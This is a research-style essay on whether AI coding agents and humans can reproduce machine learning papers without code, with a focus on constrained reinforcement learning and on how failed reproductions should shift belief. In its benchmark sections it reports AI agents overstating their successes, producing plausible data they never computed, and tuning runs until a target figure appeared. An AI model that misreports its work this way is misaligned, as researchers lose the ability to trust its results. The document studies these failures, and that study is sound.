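Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average in the main test, 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 13.2%. Most of the models often stopped early, with a message that they had finished or were stuck. When the testers removed the option to stop and changed the instructions, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%. Even then, o1 scored 43.3% on requirements about code, 4.5% on running it, and zero on matching the results.

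Eight machine learning PhD holders and students attempted four of the papers, with three attempts at each. On the three papers with a 48-hour attempt, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour. The human attempts scored only 8.9% on matching results.

The models are long out of date, but the addendum remains a limitation of the test. It answers many of the questions that make a paper hard to reimplement without code, and a team working from the CPO paper, for example, has no such addendum.

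### Reinforcement learning papers

Four of the 20 papers are about reinforcement learning. FRE trains an agent to handle new reward functions without further training. FTRL studies how agents forget old skills during fine-tuning. RICE uses explanations of an agent's behaviour to get past points where training stalls, and SAPG splits training among several policies and combines what they learn. The table gives average scores, in per cent, using the better of two set-ups for each model.

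| Paper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| FRE | 22.7 | 31.3 |
| FTRL | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| RICE | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| SAPG | 5.4 | 17.7 |
| Average of these four | 14.3 | 18.3 |
| Average of the other 16 | 21.2 | 26.0 |

Both models did worse on reinforcement learning than on the rest, though four papers are too few to show that the subject is harder.

None of the four papers proposes a constrained method. No published study appears to describe a coding agent rebuilding CPO, PPO-Lagrangian or any other constrained algorithm from its paper, so the evidence on how well agents would do this is all indirect.

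### Scores in 2026

Coding agents have become good at rerunning experiments. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have effectively solved CORE-Bench, which gives agents the original code and asks them to recover the published results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also reports high success rates when agents start from the original materials. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) studies the range between rerunning and rebuilding by removing key functions from working programs and asking agents to rewrite them from the paper.

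Salunkhe and colleagues ran the most relevant test of reproducing papers without code. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and sorted them by what had been released with each. For each paper, they set one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a computing budget. The agents got no addendum to the paper. A separate language model then checked the logs and traced every reported number back to the run that produced it.

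| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

Across all four agents, 13 of 132 attempts at papers without code succeeded. Failed attempts at all kinds of papers used only 29% of their budget on average, so computing power was not the main obstacle. In 38 of the 132 attempts, the agent implemented the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually checked the new component against a published figure before starting a long run.

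The agents' own reports were unreliable. The agents reported 128 successes, but the audit confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 but had 10, while the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reported 19 but had 27.

To save money, Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so the best systems might do considerably better. UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026) did test leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but on 93 experiments from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The best of its ten set-ups fully reproduced 14% of the experiments, and 71 of the 93 were not fully reproduced by any of them. Average partial scores ranged from 28% to 59%, so agents often completed much of the work without finishing. *PRBench* (2026), an earlier test on physics papers, had a best score of 34% and no complete successes. Some of its agents produced plausible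 data that they had not computed.

Agents can reach much higher success rates when they help define success. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent turned the claims of four papers into targets and matched all 158 over twelve runs. However, repeated runs on the same paper produced different targets and differed in how closely they matched the paper's numbers. An agent is less likely to meet a target by accident when someone else chose it in advance, as in *RECLAIM*.

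### The ICML 2026 challenge

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv invited the public to use coding agents to reproduce every paper accepted by ICML. The instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required agents to try even if no code was available, to label small-scale tests as "toy", and to publish all their scripts and logs.

Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 as fully reproduced. In 23%, it found at least one claim that an agent had falsified or disputed. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem and a loss function that differed between the paper and its code. But some claimed falsifications were wrong, and independent teams reached conflicting results on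 242 papers.

The scoring may have encouraged overconfident verdicts. A reply to ProCreations, who came second, gives the leading entrant's totals as 363 logbooks with 1,770 claims verified, 160 falsified, 3 tested at toy scale and 8 inconclusive. The entrant's 3,863 points fit a rule of two points for a verified or falsified claim, one for a toy test and none for an inconclusive result. Under such a rule, an agent earns nothing for reporting that the text doesn't settle a claim, even though that is often the right answer for a paper without code. However, Hugging Face's own team reviewed the winners' logbooks.

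An agent can also reach a verdict with very little work. In one *Falsification logbook*, the agent marked all six claims of a paper on language models as false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own numbers. It calculated, for instance, that a reported drop of 45% should be about 35%. That correction is useful if it is right, but the agent ran none of the paper's experiments.

Some of the 2,226 papers probably concern constrained reinforcement learning, so an agent's attempt at a constrained method may exist among the logbooks.

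### Finding differences between a paper and its code

When code does exist, a language model can compare it with the paper. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) measures how many differences such a comparison finds. Its dataset has 92 real cases, from 72 papers, in which someone had noticed that the code did not do what the paper described. These came from filtering and checking 10,636 bug reports and comments on GitHub and 171 published reproduction reports. Another 543 cases are artificial, made by having GPT-5 alter working programs.

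In each case, the code either does something different from the paper, lacks a step the paper describes, or contains an important step the paper leaves out. Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded ordinary bugs and any default settings that a user can change to match the paper.

The researchers then gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked for a list of differences. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real differences. GPT-5 found 70% of the artificial ones, but it had created them. False alarms were less of a problem. For 20 papers, the researchers checked the predictions that matched no known difference, and 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were correct. Reported differences are therefore worth investigating, but the models miss so many that an empty list is weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

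Steps missing from the paper were the hardest to find. A model can look for each of a paper's steps in the code, but most lines of code have no counterpart in the paper, and the model has to judge which of them matter. For example, ALGD's released code includes an extra loss term that the paper omits, and without it the agent learned nothing useful. *Dude* (2026) tries to address this by searching in both directions. One group of language-model agents checks the paper's claims against the code. Another starts from the code, discards parts with little bearing on the paper's contribution, and checks whether the paper describes the rest correctly.

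When a paper has no released code, these tools can only compare it with a reimplementation. Baumgärtner and Gurevych's collection includes some programs written by third parties. Running such a comparison on every algorithm in OmniSafe would take little effort, and might have caught the mixed sign conventions in its version of CPO.

### Trying every reading

A coding agent's main advantage over a human reimplementer is that it can easily write many versions of a program. The CPO paper, for example, leaves at least six choices open, including the damping and the line search's acceptance test. Two options for each of six choices give 64 programs, which a coding agent could write but few people would. Training them still takes a lot of compute, since five seeds each would require 320 runs per task.

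Comparing the rewards and costs of the 64 programs is useful even without the original code. If they are similar, the missing details don't matter much, and a very different published result needs an explanation. If they vary widely, the published result depends on choices that the paper doesn't report.

The agent cannot learn from these runs which version produced the published result. Suppose each wrong version has a one-in-five chance of coming close enough to the published cost and, independently, the same chance for the published reward. Two or three of the 64 would match both numbers by luck. An agent that keeps trying versions until the numbers match will probably find one, whether or not the original result was sound.

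Running the submitted program again on a clean machine, as PaperBench and *PaperBenchX* do, exposes invented numbers, but a program selected because it gives the right number will usually give that number again. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) describes an agent that did something similar. Its task was to reproduce a figure showing that a neural network had learned precise timing. When training failed, the agent used a special starting point and extra training objectives to steer the network towards the desired behaviour, then chose a saved version that showed the expected result.

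A better procedure is to choose the version on one task and then test it, unchanged, on the paper's other tasks. With the same odds, the expected number of wrong versions that match on two tasks is about 0.1. The true number is higher because similar programs tend to succeed and fail together. The agent should also publish every version it tried, so readers can judge how much selection took place.

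An agent's reimplementation that matches the published results on several tasks is good enough to serve as a baseline. The match doesn't show that the original program was correct, because a different program, even one with a bug, could have produced the same numbers.

A failure to match is also ambiguous, because the original experiment may have used a step that the paper never mentions and that none of the 64 versions would include. Half of the cases that Baumgärtner and Gurevych took from reproduction reports were omissions of this kind. In 76 of the runs by Salunkhe and colleagues, the agent carried out the method faithfully but missed the published number, and they could not separate agent error from random variation between runs and hardware. They add that only an exhaustive human reproduction could distinguish the agents' errors from errors in the papers.

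Several agents agreeing is weaker evidence than several people agreeing, especially if the agents use the same language model. For a well-known algorithm, the agents may also be remembering code instead of working from the paper. The training data of a current model probably include OmniSafe, so a version of CPO that an agent rebuilds from the text could have the same mismatched units. An obscure algorithm with no public code avoids this problem, but the agent can then check its work only against the paper.

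## What missing code does to trust in a safety result

A rebuilt algorithm can fail to reproduce a paper's results because the claim is false, the paper is incomplete, the new code has a bug, or the new experiment differs from the original in a way that matters.

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers and failed with 93. Raff did not record the reasons at the time, but later recalled four common ones: unclear notation, missing steps, missing settings, and formulas whose gradients the reader had to work out. Raff rarely suspected that a paper's results were false.

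Changed test conditions can matter even when the original code is available. Simsir and colleagues ran the released code of ALGD, the diffusion method, with its released settings but on different navigation tasks. ALGD's own experiments used one fixed layout, ended an episode after 400 steps or when the robot reached the goal, and set the cost limit at 10. Simsir and colleagues changed the layout every episode, ran each episode for 1,000 steps and set the limit at 25. Poor performance under these conditions would be little evidence against ALGD's original results.

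### How much a failure should lower belief

A short calculation shows how much depends on whether the paper is complete. It uses invented but plausible numbers:

- Before any attempt, the reader is 80% confident that the claim is true.
- A quarter of papers omit something essential, whether or not their claims are true, and every reimplementation of such a paper fails.
- If the paper is complete, a team fails 20% of the time when the claim is true and 90% of the time when it is false. (The other 10% match by luck, or by adjusting the program until it matches.)

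A true claim then fails with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40, and a false one with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true after one failure is

0.8 × 0.40 / (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.925) ≈ 0.63.

If three teams fail, belief falls only to 56%, because the teams all read the same paper. If it omits something essential, they all fail for the same reason, however independently they work. Applying the same update three times would ignore this and wrongly lower belief to 24%.

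| Evidence | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| No attempts yet | 80% |
| One failure | 63% |
| Three failures | 56% |
| Three failures, and the code shows that the paper is complete | 4% |
| Three failures, and the code shows an essential omission | 80% |

The original code is therefore most valuable after several failed reproductions. The second and third failures barely change how much a reader should trust the claim without the code, but having it lets the reader either nearly rule out the claim or disregard the failures.

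The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If belief in the claim starts at 50% instead of 80%, one failed reproduction lowers it to 30% and three lower it to 24%. A failure is also weaker evidence when the person or program attempting the reproduction usually fails. The best AI agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested succeeded with only 15% of papers without code. Even if a false claim could never be reproduced, one failure by such an agent would lower belief only from 80% to 77%.

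An algorithm designed to keep its cost right at the limit will end up slightly above it about half the time, so exceeding the limit of 25 is a poor test of a failed reproduction. If a true claim fails this test 50% of the time instead of 20%, one failure lowers belief in the claim only to 73%. A better test is whether the reimplementation's cost differs from the published one by more than the noise in both.

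### Is a rerun worth having?

Many researchers think nobody can properly check a computational result without the code. Sixteen machine learning researchers held a version of this view and wanted authors to share all their code so that others could reproduce experiments exactly. Drummond (2009) disagreed with them in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, arguing that an exact repeat is the weakest kind of confirmation and does little more than catch fraud.

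Drummond uses the speed of light as an example. In 1671, Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and inferred that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred other explanations involving Jupiter and its moons. Most scientists accepted the conclusion only after 1729, when Bradley reached it from apparent changes in the positions of stars. Bradley's evidence was convincing because it was so different from Rømer's. By the same reasoning, writing a new program tests a result more strongly than rerunning the original code, which would repeat any bug in it.

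The calculation above supports Drummond when a reimplementation succeeds. One success raises belief from 80% to 97%, a much bigger change in the odds than one failure causes. But the differences between the new program and the original, which make a success convincing, also make a failure hard to explain. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) points out that a researcher whose new program disagrees with the paper can find the reason by consulting the original code.

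Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, go further and argue that releasing code can do harm. Their main example is word2vec, a popular method for representing words as lists of numbers. Its code was released with the paper in 2013, but for six years nobody publicly documented that the code follows different steps from those the paper describes. Raff and Farris suggest that if the code had been withheld, other people's failures to reproduce the method would have forced the authors to correct the description.

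That might have happened, but researchers might also have abandoned a method that worked. Without the code, they would have found it much harder to discover that the paper and the code differed. Raff and Farris admit that they lack good evidence for this part of their argument, and they still consider open code valuable.

### What mattered in Raff's 255 attempts

Raff's study tests whether papers with public code are easier to reproduce from their text. Authors who release code might write more careful papers, or they might leave out details that readers can find in the code. Raff did not look at the authors' code, and excluded any paper whose code Raff had seen before reproducing it. A paper counted as reproduced if the new program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims.

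By that standard, Raff reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%. The table shows how the rate varied.

| Feature of the paper | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Authors released code | 92 of 136 | 68% |
| Authors released no code | 70 of 119 | 59% |
| Settings specified | 138 of 192 | 72% |
| Settings not specified | 21 of 55 | 38% |
| Detailed, code-like pseudocode | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| No pseudocode | 58 of 79 | 73% |
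| Only a terse list of steps | 23 of 57 | 40% |
| Mainly empirical | 66 of 80 | 83% |
| Mainly theoretical | 31 of 84 | 37% |
| Authors replied to questions | 22 of 26 | 85% |
| Authors did not reply | 1 of 24 | 4% |

The difference between papers with and without code was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but the 95% confidence interval for the 9-point gap runs from about −3 to +21 points, so the true effect could be sizeable. However, the exclusion rule may have inflated the success rate for papers with code. If Raff got stuck on a difficult paper and looked at its code, he excluded it from the study, whereas a difficult paper without code counted as a failure.

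Readability had the strongest relationship with successful reproduction. Raff reproduced all 45 papers that needed only one reading and 14 of the 75 that needed six or more. The number of readings is a partly circular measure, though, because people reread a paper when their program doesn't work. The effect of authors' replies may also be exaggerated. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* suggests that authors who expected their results to hold up may have been more willing to help.

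It is unclear how far these results apply to safe reinforcement learning. Raff does not list reinforcement learning among the topics covered, and one person made every reproduction attempt. Many of the papers also described well-known algorithms that were explained in lecture notes and other guides. The findings on settings and theory still suggest that constrained methods will be hard to reproduce, because their papers often contain long derivations but omit how to train the cost critic or the multiplier's initial value.

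### Later studies

Few people have repeated this kind of study, probably because, as Raff and colleagues note, it takes so much work. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues seem to contradict Raff in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024). They tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers and fully or partly reproduced six of the seven with public code and data, but only five of the 15 with data alone.

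However, they used the original code where it existed, so they were mostly comparing reruns with reimplementations, whereas Raff reimplemented everything. The studies are compatible if code makes a paper's results easier to reproduce but is weak evidence of how well the paper describes its method.

Gundersen and colleagues also limited each attempt to 40 hours, and ten of the 15 attempts without code ran out of time. One of Raff's eventual successes took four and a half years, on and off. The sample is small, too. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

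Coakley and colleagues nevertheless used these two success rates to estimate that 64% of the empirical papers at five large AI conferences in 2024 were reproducible. They based the estimate on what the papers documented and did not try to reproduce them. The two rates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 49% to 97% for papers with code and data and 15% to 58% for those with data alone.

Having the code does not guarantee that a result can be fully reproduced. *CORE-Bench* (2024) examined reports from a 2022 reproducibility challenge and found that 10 of the 28 papers with complete code and data had been only partly reproduced.

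### Where the reported gains came from

In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) used released code to correct published explanations of earlier results. They studied Q-Prop, Stein control variates and LAX, three methods for ordinary reinforcement learning designed to reduce noise in the policy gradient, the estimate of how to change the policy to earn more reward.

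A common way to reduce this noise is to subtract a prediction from the estimated advantage of each action. If the prediction depends only on the state, the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged. The three methods used a prediction φ that also depended on the action. Because that would shift the average, they added a correction:

gradient = (A − φ) ∇log π + ∇E[φ].

Here A is the estimated advantage, π is the probability of the chosen action, and E[φ] is the average prediction over all actions the policy might choose.

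Q-Prop's program divided the advantage estimate minus the control variate (A − φ) by its standard deviation but did not divide the correction term. This biased the gradient, although the paper described an unbiased method. When Tucker and colleagues divided both terms, Q-Prop did no better than TRPO on two simulated robots, over ten seeds. The published program beat both, but its gain came from dividing only one term, which contradicted the paper's explanation.

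The other two methods had different problems. The paper on Stein control variates reported noise reductions of up to a millionfold, but these came from a poorly trained critic, and a prediction based on the state alone reduced the noise by about as much. LAX's improvement disappeared once two errors in its code for continuous control tasks were corrected.

Someone who rebuilt Q-Prop from the paper would probably have got results like TRPO's. They could have correctly concluded that the method as described gives no advantage, but they could not have known that the original program did learn faster, or why. Even Q-Prop's five authors may not have known why. Four of them also co-wrote the critique, which says the work would have been impossible without the released code. The code review left out a fourth method because its code was not yet available.

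Simsir and colleagues found an undescribed loss term in ALGD, which shows that the same thing can happen with constrained methods. This discovery also depended on released code.

### Unequal tuning

A paper can report accurate numbers from a correct program and still exaggerate how much better its method is. Researchers know their own method well and have a reason to keep improving its settings, but they often run competing methods with default settings that weren't chosen for the tasks being tested.

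Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and that reasonable settings give rewards with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the researchers try ten settings for their own algorithm and report the best, it will score about 4.6 points above average. The other algorithm, run once with a typical setting, will score about average. The paper would then report a gain of about 4.6 points that came entirely from trying more settings.

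Simsir and colleagues describe their tuning in enough detail to show how uneven tuning can be. They tuned five settings separately for each task for their own method, RADPO. They did no per-task tuning for PPO-Lagrangian, not even of its multiplier's learning rate, which they did tune for RADPO. They retuned CAL and RESPO to some extent. ALGD kept its released settings but made 40 times as many learning updates per step as RADPO on PointGoal1, so not every difference favoured RADPO.

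RADPO earned the highest average reward on both goal-reaching tasks. Readers can't tell from the published comparison whether tuning PPO-Lagrangian as thoroughly would shrink that lead. Tuning can make that much difference. On what appears to be the same task, published rewards for PPO-Lagrangian range from 9.4 to 21.8 at similar costs. Uneven tuning is also one possible reason CPO beat a Lagrangian method in 2017 but lost to two in 2019.

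Default settings are fair if the question is how well an algorithm works without expert tuning, but then the new method should also use one set of settings for every task. If the question is which method is best after tuning, each method should get the same number of tuning trials, and the paper should report that number.

Missing code makes it harder to correct a comparison that favors a new method because its rivals ran with poor settings. The rival algorithms' developers can easily rerun the comparison with better settings if the new method's code is public. Otherwise they first have to rebuild the method, and may then give it settings as poor as those their own algorithms received.

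### Claims that survive without code

Readers can check a theorem from the paper alone, but the theorem holds only under its assumptions. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) stresses that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. It distinguishes three levels of safety: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the system is merely encouraged to satisfy. It puts expected-cost limits, the kind CPO and PPO-Lagrangian use, in the lowest level.

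Schoellig and colleagues list "none" for the intrinsic guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of how actions affect the surroundings. Other approaches can offer stronger guarantees if the designer knows more. For example, some control methods can guarantee that a constraint always holds if the designer knows how large the model's errors can be.

RADPO has a theorem that shows what a reader can and can't learn without code. Suppose the safety multiplier λ starts at 0, has an upper bound λ_max and a learning rate η, and never has to be cut back to its upper bound. After N updates, the average of the cost estimates used to adjust it is at most

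d + d λ_max / (η N).

On PointGoal1, the limit d is 25, λ_max is 10 and η is 0.005. Training lasts 3 million steps in 1,000-step episodes, and λ changes only when episodes finish, so N is at most 3,000. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee an average below about 41.7, well above the limit. Readers can work this out from the paper, but they need a record of the training run to check whether λ stayed below its upper bound. Simsir and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that any particular policy or episode is safe. CPO's theorem is also very weak at the settings used in its paper.

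A measured violation rate is different, because it describes what one program did in one simulator. Without the code, readers have to trust that the program matches the description, counts costs as stated and ran in the stated version of the task. Raff's experience suggests that researchers usually report their work honestly, but trust in their reports is not a good enough basis for deciding that a robot is safe to use near people.

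### What to publish instead of code

Authors who can't release their training code could still release the trained policy, along with any statistics it uses to scale its observations. Others could then measure the policy's cost. If 300 independent test episodes contain no violation, the true share of episodes with a violation is probably below 1% (the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of episodes). If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, 900 episodes would measure the average cost to within about 2 points. These tests would check the claim that matters most to someone who wants to use the policy, but they would not show whether the training method works reliably or was safe during training.

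Other material would help people rebuild the method:

| Material | What it would help to check |
|---|---|
| Inputs and correct outputs for one small update | Signs, units and missing steps |
| The cost of every test episode, for every seed | Averages, noise and rare disasters |
| Logs of λ, predicted cost and measured cost | Why a rebuilt program behaves differently during training |
| All settings, and the number tried for each method | Whether the comparison was fair |
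| Results for a public program on the same tasks | Differences between simulators |

The first item could take only a few lines. For CPO, printing the earlier two-parameter example with its correct step would be enough to expose a sign error like OmniSafe's.

Journals can encourage this kind of reporting. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe how the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* introduced checklists, structured abstracts, badges for shared material and published reports of independent reproductions. Such reports would give people a reason to finish a reimplementation and publish the outcome even if the reimplementation fails.

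Companies that withhold code to protect a commercial advantage may also object to releasing a trained policy, which competitors could copy. They have much less reason to withhold episode costs or the number of settings they tried, since neither would let a competitor copy the program.
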